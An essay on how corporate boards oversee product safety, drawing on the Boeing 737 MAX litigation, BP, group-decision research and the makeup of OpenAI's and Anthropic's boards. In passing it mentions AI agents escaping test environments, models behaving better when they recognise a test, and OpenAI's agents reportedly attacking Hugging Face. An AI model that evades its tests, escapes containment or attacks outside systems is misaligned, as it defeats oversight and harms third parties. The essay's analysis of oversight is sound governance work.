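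### What Boeing's directors heard about the 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on both flights it repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing's manuals had told pilots almost nothing about the software.

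Judge Zurn (2021) refused to dismiss the main claim in a lawsuit that Boeing shareholders brought against the company's directors (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). She had to decide only whether the claim could go ahead, so she took her facts from the shareholders' complaint and the documents attached to it. The directors later settled, so no trial tested the allegations. But many of the allegations rest on Boeing's own minutes and emails, which makes them more reliable than ordinary accusations.

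According to the complaint, the board approved the MAX in August 2011 without any director asking how larger engines might affect the plane's safety. Directors asked about schedules, engine options and penalties in customer contracts, because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient plane. They then authorized the chief executive to settle the design and build the plane without coming back to the board.

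Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none had airplane safety in its charter. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The company's internal Safety Review Board received employees' concerns but had no way to report to the directors. In summer 2018, a manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, told his superiors that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but neither his warning nor the employees' concerns reached the board.

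After the crash in Indonesia, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to email the directors and told them the fleet was safe. Their first call about the crash was optional, and there are no minutes of it. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for eight topics, including factory delays, another five for a legal memo that covered the crash, and ten for compliance risks. In February it decided to put off any investigation of its own.

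The directors could have learned more from public sources. On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an emergency order about the sensor problem. Five days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing hadn't told pilots or airlines about MCAS. One director, Arthur Collins, sent Muilenburg a summary of the article. Muilenburg told the board that the article was wrong, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone pressed him.

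### The risk estimate the board didn't see

Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MCAS software, if left unchanged, would cause one fatal crash in the existing MAX fleet every two to three years on average. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. It started rewriting the software, but management told the directors that the plane was safe.

If crashes happen at random, once every T years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T). The second crash came 132 days (0.36 years) after the first. Under the estimate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 17% if crashes averaged one every two years, and about 11% if they averaged one every three.

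The FAA had ordered Boeing to add emergency instructions to the flight manual, which should have lowered the risk while Boeing fixed the software. The estimate of 11% to 17% doesn't include any reduction from those instructions, but even half that risk would have been extraordinarily high for an airliner. A director from banking could have seen this as easily as an aerospace engineer, if management had passed on the estimate.

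### What Delaware law requires of directors

Under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. Shareholders have to show either that the directors never set up any system to report serious risks to them, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored it. Either way, shareholders must also show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Judges call this one of the hardest claims in corporate law to win.

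The claim became easier to bring in 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of an ice cream company whose products had killed three people. The court held that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes food, and that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing and airplane safety. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place her ruling among recent cases in which the Delaware court found that independent directors might be liable after a product-safety disaster.

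Zurn pointed to four gaps at Boeing:

- No committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety.
- The board didn't discuss airplane safety on a regular schedule.
- Management had no duty to report to the board on airplane safety, so it chose what to tell directors, and most of it was favorable.
- Warnings that managers knew about never reached the board.

Directors could have closed all four gaps without appointing an engineer. Zurn also wrote that boards have wide discretion in how they monitor safety and that her list isn't a set of rules. A board of generalists that created a safety committee and took its reports seriously would probably be safe from this kind of claim, even if its members couldn't judge the reports.

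Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and the safety of their models is as central to their business as airplane safety is to Boeing's. Their directors could argue that the doctrine applies less strictly to them, because Zurn also relied on aviation being heavily regulated, and AI has far fewer rules. But they would be unwise to rely on passing whatever official checks exist. Boeing's directors said they had followed the FAA's review of the MAX, but Zurn held that meeting regulatory requirements didn't show that the board was monitoring safety.

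### What Boeing changed before the door-plug failure

Five days after the second crash, Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded fellow director David Calhoun that at Medtronic, a medical device company where both had been directors, every board meeting began with product safety. So both men already knew of a better way to run a board. Even so, Collins wanted to avoid giving the impression "that the board has lost confidence in management".

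In April 2019 Boeing's board set up a temporary committee on airplane safety and spent over two hours on the MAX. Only one director attended more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee.

The board also gained directors with relevant careers. John Richardson, a former head of the US Navy who had run the same nuclear propulsion program as Bowman, joined in October 2019. In 2021 Boeing added David Joyce, who had led General Electric's jet engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general and airline pilot.

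The settlement, which Zurn approved in February 2022, made some of these changes binding. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Boeing agreed to:

- add one more director with experience in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight
- have at least three directors with knowledge, experience or expertise in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight
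- have its chief safety officer and chief compliance officer report to the safety committee
- keep the jobs of chief executive and chair separate
- appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns.

Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* reported that Boeing had a year to find the additional director. The standard for the three directors is loose because "engineering" alone is enough, so someone who had designed telephones could count. An AI company's promise to appoint directors with "technology experience" would be similarly loose, since a former head of sales at a software firm could qualify.

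The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement (Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*). Before the filing, people familiar with the deal didn't expect it to include an admission of wrongdoing (Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*). The threat of personal liability may therefore worry directors less than the doctrine suggests.

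On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the two seats nearest the hole were empty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at the Renton factory, whose manager had warned his superiors in 2018, had removed the panel during a repair without recording the removal.

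In June 2025 the investigators concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also found at least ten years of compliance problems in Boeing's process for removing parts. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 had already found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

No director could have noticed the four missing bolts, but a safety committee exists to catch patterns like a decade of trouble with one procedure, and Boeing's committee was over four years old when the door plug failed. The committee may have prevented other failures that the public never heard about. Still, the door plug failure shows that expert directors, a safety committee and mandatory reports weren't enough to fix a factory that had been in trouble for years.

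### No expertise, no reporting line, or cost pressure

Each of the three usual explanations fits part of the record.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No expertise on the board | No BP director had a background in refineries or process safety. The complaint says many Boeing seats went to political insiders and financial executives | BP's managers also misread injury rates. Boeing's door plug failed after experts had joined the board |
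| No reporting line | Boeing had no safety committee, and employees' warnings stopped below the board | BP had a safety committee and yearly reports before Texas City. Boeing had both before the door-plug failure |
| Cost pressure | BP ordered a 25% budget cut at Texas City. Boeing rejected a safeguard against false sensor readings because of cost and pilot training | Baker and colleagues couldn't tell whether BP had deliberately withheld money. Many companies under similar pressure have no disaster |

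A lack of expertise probably mattered more at BP than at Boeing. BP's directors received reports on process safety for years, and a director from the industry would have known that a falling injury rate was the wrong measure. That director might have asked about leaks and overdue inspections at each refinery, which could have exposed the problems at Texas City.

At Boeing, the reporting line mattered more than expertise, at least between the two crashes. The directors lacked the FAA's estimate, the results of Boeing's own analysis and the warnings from the factory, and could have understood all three without being engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. If the person in charge of the engineering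 missed the danger, a part-time director who had once been an engineer would probably have missed it too.

The House report mainly blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, management's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

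Boeing's board also had more relevant experience than critics often acknowledge. Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral from the Navy's submarine force, which has strict safety standards. But eleven days after the second crash, Giambastiani sent Muilenburg an article and highlighted a comment suggesting that the pilots were at fault. He later chaired the temporary committee and pushed for safety reports to go to the board. His experience seems to have become useful only after the board assigned him to ask about safety.

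Cost pressure at both companies helps explain why the hazards existed and why managers had reasons to play them down, but it can't explain why the directors didn't find out. A board exists partly to resist that pressure, which most directors of a company losing orders to a rival will feel themselves.

The BP and Boeing disasters alone can't establish whether missing board expertise leads to disasters. Investigators look for what was missing after something has gone wrong, and nobody has counted the refiners and manufacturers that had no safety expert on the board and avoided disaster. The evidence is more useful for identifying how boards can fail than for measuring how much a new director reduces those failures.

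### Where the comparison with AI holds

Boeing stressed how little the MAX differed from the previous 737 because a small change meant a quicker FAA review and cheaper pilot training. AI companies also have reasons to describe a new model as a modest step. In both cases, directors need to ask which differences could be dangerous, even if they are a small part of the product, as MCAS was of the MAX.

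Boeing also analyzed the safety of MCAS for the FAA in 2014 but never updated the assessment after changing the system in 2016 so that it could switch on at low speeds. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing a model, then giving it better software or wider access before release without testing it again. Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although its own tests had found that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. Directors of an AI company could look for similar assumptions, such as how quickly staff would notice that an agent had escaped its test environment, and ask what would happen if it took three times as long.

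### Where it breaks down

Refineries and aircraft have established engineering standards. Aircraft designers try to ensure that no single fault can bring down a plane, so an independent engineer who learned that MCAS depended on one sensor would have known something was wrong, whatever Boeing's management said. Baker and colleagues could measure BP against its own internal standards and good practice elsewhere in the industry. There is no comparable agreed rule for how many safeguards an AI agent needs or how thoroughly to test the agent.

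A specialist director on an AI board therefore has less to cite when management disagrees, but the board may need the specialist more. Where a standard exists, a generalist can ask whether the product meets it, and an auditor can usually answer. Where there is no standard, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and management will make that judgment if no director can.

AI also has no long record of accidents. The FAA could estimate the danger from MCAS within days of the first crash because it had decades of data on aircraft and their parts. More than 216 incident reports between 2004 and 2019 involved failed sensors of the kind MCAS used. AI companies can draw on only a handful of publicly known incidents with agents, mostly from 2026.

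Boeing's board had nearly six years between approving the MAX and the first deliveries, while directors of an AI company may have only a few months. An AI model may also behave better during a test because it recognizes the test, which a faulty aircraft sensor can't do. Bowman and Richardson spent their careers on reactors that couldn't do this, so even a director with an excellent record in another dangerous industry would have to learn that a model's test results may not show how it behaves in use.

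## Whether one expert director is enough

Investigators asked BP to appoint one expert director, while Boeing's settlement with its shareholders required at least three. A frontier AI company faces a similar choice, because each additional specialist takes a seat that could go to someone else. Research on company boards and small groups can help, although none of it is about AI safety.

### What MIT found about savvy boards

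The MIT Center for Information Systems Research, which studies how companies use technology, also arrived at the number three. In 2019 its researchers looked for directors with "digital savvy", meaning an understanding of how emerging technologies will affect businesses' success over the next decade. They searched surveys, interviews, company communications and the biographies of 40,000 directors for words that suggested this kind of experience, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*.

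Woerner reports in *Digitally Savvy Boards* that 24% of boards at US-listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue had at least three digitally savvy directors. Those companies outperformed others in their industries by about 30% on several measures. Companies with one or two savvy directors did not have this advantage. One chair told the researchers that the first savvy director changed little and the first two mostly talked to each other, but with three, "digital became part of every board conversation".

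In 2024 the team repeated the search on current companies. It found that 72% of boards had three or more savvy directors, and their companies no longer performed better. The researchers then wrote a new list of 162 search terms focused on newer technologies, especially AI, and applied it to 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies. Under the new list, 26% of boards qualified. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a share of the money shareholders have in the business) averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industries, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

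These studies measure words in directors' biographies, which are a poor guide to what directors know. Companies have a reason to add fashionable terms, so some of the jump from 24% to 72% may have come from rewritten biographies rather than greater expertise.

The second result is also weaker than it looks, because the advantage reappeared only after the researchers changed their criteria. Woerner's explanation that the older skills had become standard is plausible, but the new list needs testing on later years because it was chosen after the earlier results were known. Directors should distrust a pass mark that staff chose after seeing the scores for the same reason. The biographies and the financial results came from the same period, so savvy directors may have improved their companies, or successful companies may have attracted savvy directors. Woerner notes that the companies with savvy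 boards were probably larger to begin with.

Even if savvy directors do raise profits, that is little evidence that they improve safety. A board that delayed a dangerous model would lower its company's return on equity that year, and the data would not show the disaster it prevented. It would therefore look worse than a board that approved the model and got lucky.

The finding about one, two and three directors may not depend on technology. Several women told the MIT team that boards also started to benefit from having women on them when there were three. Perhaps a small minority struggles to be heard on any subject. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in experiments.

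### When one member knows something the others don't

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first study of what researchers now call a hidden profile. They gave members of a group different information, so that no one could find the best answer alone but the group could by pooling what its members knew.

A board can easily vote to release a model even when its directors together know more reasons against release than for it. Suppose three directors all know from management's papers that a model scored below its threshold and that its safeguards held. One has also heard that testers ran out of time, another that the model often recognized tests, and the third that staff tested the safeguards on an earlier version. Each director knows two reasons to release the model and one reason not to, so all three would vote to release it, although together they know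 three reasons not to. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example with three people judging a suspect.

Groups often fail to use information that only some of their members have. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (2024), Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt gave groups of three to six people up to 15 minutes to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Only 23 of the 44 groups they analyzed chose the right one. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, because Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

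One explanation is that people mention and repeat the facts everyone already knows, as *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes. On a board, those facts usually come from management's briefing. But sharing more facts doesn't fully solve the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion record containing all the facts. Most still didn't choose the right candidate.

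A specialist's warning may do little if it reaches the other directors after they have made up their minds. A board could send out the specialist's notes with or before management's recommendation, instead of waiting for the specialist to speak at the meeting.

Disagreement also helps groups make better decisions. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports on 135 three-person groups that each had to choose a candidate. When all three members started out preferring the same wrong candidate, they hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even if nobody initially preferred the right candidate, mainly because they discussed the choice more intensively. They did better still if one member preferred the right candidate from the start. A single dissenter helped as much as three people with three different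 views, which is encouraging for a board with one specialist, as long as that specialist says openly that the others may be wrong.

The person running the meeting can also make a difference. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. Groups with this help agreed on the right candidate more often, though still only 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. The model didn't have the right answer, so a chair with no technical background could probably do the same three jobs. Because the other groups had no facilitator, the study doesn't show that a model would do better than a good chair.

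*Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with an appointed devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which might make those decisions harder to carry out. A board would probably do better to rotate the role of devil's advocate among its directors than to give it permanently to its one safety expert.

These were mostly strangers making an imaginary hiring decision in a few minutes. Directors work together for years and know which of them is the expert. That could make them listen more carefully or stop thinking about the subject themselves.

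### How often would someone spot the flaw?

A simple calculation shows what a board gains from each kind of director. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how often directors spot flaws in safety reports.

Suppose a report contains one serious flaw, and a specialist has a 70% chance of spotting it. Three other directors, who understand the subject but aren't specialists, each have a 40% chance. If the three judge independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one spots it is about 78%, higher than the specialist's.

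If all three directors rely on the same management briefing, they may notice and miss the same things. In the extreme case, their combined chance of noticing a problem is 40%, the same as one director's.

| Directors who read the report | If they judge independently | If their blind spots overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 70% | 70% |
| Three literate directors | 78% | 40% |
| Two specialists | 91% | 70% |
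| One specialist and three literate directors | 94% | 70% |

If the briefing determined what all three directors noticed in just 22% of cases, and they judged independently in the rest, they would do no better than the specialist. Giving every director the same course and the same papers would therefore waste much of the benefit of having three. It would be better for one director to meet the outside assessors, another to talk to the testers and a third to read the internal audit.

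The calculation leaves out false alarms. If each of the three also had a 10% chance of objecting to a sound report, at least one would object to 27% of sound reports, and the board might start to ignore them. The calculation also assumes that noticing a flaw is enough, but a director who notices one still has to persuade the others.

### How a lone expert fails

Many boards have an AI expert who is poorly placed to use that expertise. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood examined 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed markets for the MSCI Institute. By June 2025, 25% had a director with AI expertise, up from 15% in December 2021. Only 14% had one who was also independent, had a financial stake in the company's success, had enough time, and held an influential role on the board. These checks are crude because they rely on public records, but they help identify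 how an expert's knowledge can go unused.

The other directors may accept whatever the expert says. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) cites a management professor's view that Enron's board missed a massive fraud partly because directors deferred to their financially sophisticated colleagues. People interviewed for the paper about board appointments mentioned cybersecurity experts as a present-day example. The paper's evidence comes from cases and interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is.

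Supporters of specialists can reply that directors who don't defer to a colleague will defer to an executive instead. Shapira and Nili doubt that this reply is sufficient, because directors may trust a fellow director even more readily than an executive. But an executive at a frontier AI company may have a launch date to meet, so too much trust in an independent specialist is probably the smaller danger. A board can limit this danger by having every director, including the specialist, write down a view before the meeting, which also reveals disagreement before the group settles on a position.

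A board with only one AI specialist has none when that person is ill, traveling or disqualified by a conflict of interest. MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* warned that AI experts might be in such demand that they would join too many boards. Tufford and colleagues later found that most served on only one, though they counted only corporate boards. Even a professor with a single directorship may be unable to read hundreds of pages in the week before a release. The board could require a specialist or a named substitute to be present for any release decision, and pay for staff to read the evidence between decisions.

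An expert director may come to see the risks as management does, especially if the company might later fund the expert's research or hire the expert's students. The board's independent members, not the chief executive, should therefore choose the expert and publish any ties the expert has to the company. The MSCI test counts directors as motivated if they own at least $150,000 of the company's shares or have to build up a holding. That may suit investors, but it favors the wrong directors for a safety committee, because owning shares gives a director a reason to dislike delays. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no financial stake in the company.

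**Isolation.** The expert may have little effect on the board's decisions. The MSCI study counted a committee seat or a leadership role as influence, and AI experts failed that condition more often than any other. Shapira and Nili add that directors with very different backgrounds may lack the common ground to communicate well, and that specialists may speak up less outside their own subject. At a frontier AI company, a safety researcher might say nothing about the budget or the chief executive's pay, although both affect how much testing gets done. A seat on the safety committee helps, and so does a chair who asks the specialist what each major decision would mean for safety.

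### Which tasks need a specialist

A board needs a specialist to make judgments that depend on details other directors can't check, such as whether testers tried hard enough, whether a new test is weaker than the one it replaced, and which outside assessors to trust.

The whole board should decide how much risk to accept, how much money and computing power the safety team gets, and whether to keep the chief executive. Technical knowledge informs these decisions but can't settle them. A specialist could reliably judge that a safeguard will fail once in a thousand attempts, but would have no special authority on whether that failure rate is acceptable. If a committee has the power to stop a release, its other members still need to understand the specialist's reasons well enough to defend a delay to colleagues, investors and staff.

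### Why two specialists differ from one

The main benefit of a second specialist is that someone else on the board can question the first one's judgment. If the two disagree about a test, the other directors can't just defer to the expert and have to ask what the disagreement is about. If they agree, their warning is harder to dismiss. Suppose the board is persuaded 50% of the time when one specialist warns it and 90% of the time when two do. If each specialist has the 70% chance of spotting a flaw used above, a board with one specialist would act on the flaw 35% of the time, and a board with two who judge independently would act 65% of the time. These figures are again illustrative, but in this example the gain comes from persuasion as well as detection.

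In experiments reported in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, two people of similar ability did better together than either did alone, while pairs of very unequal ability did worse than their better member. The experiments tested simple perception, which is very different from reading a safety report. Still, a specialist may get more useful criticism from another specialist than from a director who has only taken a course in the subject.

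Much of the benefit of a second expert disappears if both experts come from the same research circle, as the table's last column suggests. OpenAI's committee, which has two safety researchers, would gain more from someone who knows biology than from a third safety researcher. Two specialists could also end up talking mostly to each other, as the chair in the MIT study found, unless the other directors know enough to join in.

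Too many specialists could make a board worse. *When experts become liabilities* followed 1,307 American banks from 1996 to 2012. Among banks growing quickly or operating in unpredictable markets, those with a higher proportion of bankers on the board were more likely to fail. This is a correlation, and banks that took unusual risks may have recruited more bankers. But frontier AI companies are also growing fast in unpredictable conditions, so the result is a reason to keep AI researchers well short of a majority on the board.

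## Who sits on the boards of frontier AI companies now

Two of the nine OpenAI Foundation directors compared below have worked as machine-learning researchers. On Anthropic's board, only the chief executive has. Most of the other directors on the two boards have run companies, managed money or worked in government.

The comparison covers only these two companies, so its patterns may not hold at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX (xAI's parent) or the Chinese and European developers.

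### How the tables code careers

A skill counts as shown if the member has held a job whose main work required it. Work that touched on the skill, or used a similar one in another field, counts as related experience. A seat on a safety committee or on Anthropic's trust doesn't count, since otherwise every member would qualify. "Evaluations" means the ability to read evaluation results and interpretability evidence.

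Under this strict rule, running an AI company counts only as related experience in machine learning, because a chief executive can hire people who understand the models. Some choices are debatable, and readers who prefer a looser rule can also count the last column.

### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026, and Paul Christiano joined them in September. The table leaves out anyone else who has joined since. Most of the career details come from short profiles by The Information and Inside Philanthropy.

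| Director | Role | Career | Skills shown | Related experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Machine-learning professor | Machine learning, evaluations | Information security: research on bypassing models' safeguards |
| Paul Christiano | SSC | Alignment researcher, government evaluator of AI models | Machine learning, evaluations, rare catastrophes | National security: tested models for dangerous capabilities |
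| Paul Nakasone | SSC | Army general, former head of the National Security Agency | Information security, national security | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | SSC | Chief executive of Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | None | Machine learning: ran engineering at a software company |
| Nicole Seligman | On the SSC in 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None | None |
| Bret Taylor | Chairs the board | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, co-founder of the AI company Sierra | None | Machine learning: runs an AI company |
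| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Technology executive | None | Machine learning: runs an AI company |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | None | Evaluations: medical evidence |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Infrastructure investor | None | None |

It isn't clear whether Seligman is still on the committee. The other four members together cover all five skills, and would still do so without D'Angelo.

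That is better coverage than either of Anthropic's oversight bodies has, but it is recent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Christiano hadn't joined yet, and the committee had four of the five skills. Not For Private Gain called that period the "most significant test yet" of OpenAI's governance. The public still doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, so we can't tell from the episode whether its members' skills helped.

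The separate board of OpenAI's commercial company has much less technical skill, because the safety researchers Kolter and Christiano have no vote on it. This follows from Delaware's conditions for the restructuring, which protect their independence but limit them to speaking when the company's directors discuss a budget or a new data center.

None of the four directors known to be on the committee has a background in biology either. Desmond-Hellmann, a doctor who used to run the Gates Foundation, already sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so she could join the committee without taking up a new board seat.

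### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic has seven directors. According to KSL, the company's October prospectus listed two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, as the members of the safety and risk committee. The table also covers the four trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Member | Role | Career | Skills shown | Related experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | None | Evaluations: evidence from drug trials |
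| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former White House deputy chief of staff | None | National security: senior White House job |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Led research at OpenAI, earlier a research scientist at Google | Machine learning | Evaluations: supervised research on models |
| Daniela Amodei | President, chairs the board | Ran safety and policy at OpenAI, earlier a risk manager at Stripe | None | Evaluations: managed safety work |
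| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix | None | Machine learning: ran a company that relies on recommendation software |
| Jay Kreps | Director | Co-founder of the data-software company Confluent | None | Machine learning: built data systems |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Venture capital investor | None | None |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chairs the trust | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | None | None |
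| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | National security | None |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Rare catastrophes: financial crises | None |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Physicist, former Harvard dean | None | Evaluations: physics experiments. National security: advises the US government on defense |

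Neither member of the safety committee has a career that shows any of the five skills, though Narasimhan comes closest. A drug company has to persuade outside regulators that a product is safe before selling it, and it normally has to say beforehand what result would count as success. A director from that industry would find it natural to ask when staff set the pass mark for a dangerous-capability test. Narasimhan is probably also better placed than anyone on OpenAI's committee to find the right people to ask about biological risk. But drug company chief executives review trial results more often than they design trials, and Narasimhan still has Novartis to run.

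Anthropic valued Chris Liddell's experience in technology, governance and public policy, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. As a former finance chief, he knows how companies present figures to their boards and how audits work, so he could push for an independent internal audit of safety testing. He would have to rely on others to judge whether the auditors understood the testing.

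A committee of two is also reduced to one if a member is traveling in the week before a release, and neither member can outvote the other if they disagree. Adding a third member with experience of testing models would solve both problems, although Anthropic would have to find that person a seat on its board of seven.

The chair of the board is also an executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Daniela Amodei as both president and chairperson. Her brother is the chief executive. The roles of chair and chief executive are therefore formally separate, as they now are at Boeing, but a director who wants to criticize management has to do it in a meeting that an executive runs. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the natural person to arrange meetings without the executives.

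### Where the research skill sits

OpenAI has put its researchers on a committee above the company, whereas Anthropic has most of its researchers in management. In November 2025 Anthropic's senior staff included Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jan Leike, who used to co-lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI (Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025)), neither of whom is a director.

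Kaplan and the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah still influence who becomes a director. They and Anthropic's five other co-founders each have one vote in the company that casts the founders' votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders' company therefore has much more technical skill than the trust.

Anthropic gains some advantages from having a chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has done the research himself. He can notice when his staff's evidence is weak, and directors can put technical questions to him directly. Few chief executives have warned so often about the dangers of their own product. But the board also needs to check his judgment, and no outside director or trustee has the background to do that without help. If Amodei told the board that the testers had drawn out a model's full ability, the outside directors would need METR or another evaluator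 to tell them whether he was right.

At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano could argue about the same claim with the company's researchers and with each other. Only their discussions with each other can take place without management in the room, and these have been possible since September.

### Which skills are rarest

Six of the 20 people in the two tables have careers that clearly show at least one of the five skills.

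| Skill | People whose careers show it | Including related experience |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | 8 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 7 |
| Information security | 1 | 2 |
| National security | 2 | 5 |
| Rare catastrophes | 2 | 2 |

Information security is the rarest skill under the strict rule and among the rarest under the looser one. Nakasone is the only person with a career in it, and Kolter is the only other person with related experience. Nobody on Anthropic's board or its trust has either. Anthropic hired a chief information security officer from Netflix in 2025, but he is part of management and would be defending the company's security to the directors.

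This gap is strange for a company whose model weights are among the most valuable files in the world, and the *Financial Times* reported weaknesses in its defenses the same month. But the report described similar weaknesses at OpenAI, where Nakasone had been a director for more than two years, so one director with a security background evidently isn't enough to secure a company.

Christiano and Bernanke are the two people whose careers show judgment about rare catastrophes. Christiano has spent years studying how AI developers might lose control of their models, which hasn't happened. Bernanke helped manage an actual financial crisis, which economists could compare with earlier ones, and he had to make urgent decisions when economic models had stopped working. Christiano knows much more about the disaster that AI companies worry about. It would be useful to have them on the same committee,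 but they oversee rival companies.

The looser rule adds five people each to machine learning and evaluations, the biggest difference between the two rules. The five added for machine learning have mostly run technology companies. Those added for evaluations know how to judge evidence in medicine or physics, or have managed people who work on AI models. Stubbs, for example, has recently written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI when a model can give different answers to the same question, according to Kahn. Anyone who has thought about that problem will understand why a few clean trials prove little, but Stubbs may not know whether a tester's prompts were strong enough.

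### How the companies explain their choices

Both companies describe their boards as mixtures of expertise. When it appointed Ogunlesi, OpenAI said he would add to the board's "depth across technical, AI safety, cybersecurity, regulatory, economic, nonprofit and governance domains". At that time, Kolter was the board's only safety researcher and Nakasone was its only cybersecurity expert. A board with only one expert in a field lacks depth there, because no other director can fill in when that expert is absent or conflicted, or catch the expert's mistakes.

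The case for a finance expert is still reasonable. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of money for data centers, and a director who understands infrastructure deals can tell whether a contract commits the company to releasing models on a schedule. A company that has to pay for computing power whether or not it can sell the model has a strong reason not to delay its release, and safety researchers reading the contract could easily miss that incentive.

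Anthropic explained its choice of Narasimhan in terms of safety. It said that getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale" was what it thought about every day, and that he had been doing exactly that for years. The trust and the company have given similarly specific reasons for choosing trustees:

- Bernanke would help the trust anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies (Anthropic).
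- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who joined the trust earlier, would bring knowledge of law and international affairs as AI becomes a factor in competition between countries (Anthropic).
- Stubbs had followed the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", in Daniela Amodei's words.

Only the last of these is about willingness to disagree. The first two concern AI's effects on economies and governments, which matter a great deal to a trust whose purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity but have little to do with whether a particular model is safe to release.

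Anthropic's prospectus says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke covers public policy, and Shah, who runs a global health organization, covers social enterprise. No trustee clearly covers AI safety. In late October the trust had four of its intended five members, Stubbs having taken one of two empty seats. It could still cover all four fields by giving the last seat to a safety researcher.

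*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's governance is weak and opaque, and that the trust has appointed at least one director with no visible focus on existential risk. None of the five outside directors made a career in AI safety, so the complaint probably applies to everyone the trust has chosen. But a director can take a danger seriously without having worked on it, and outsiders may not know, because they don't see what directors say in meetings.

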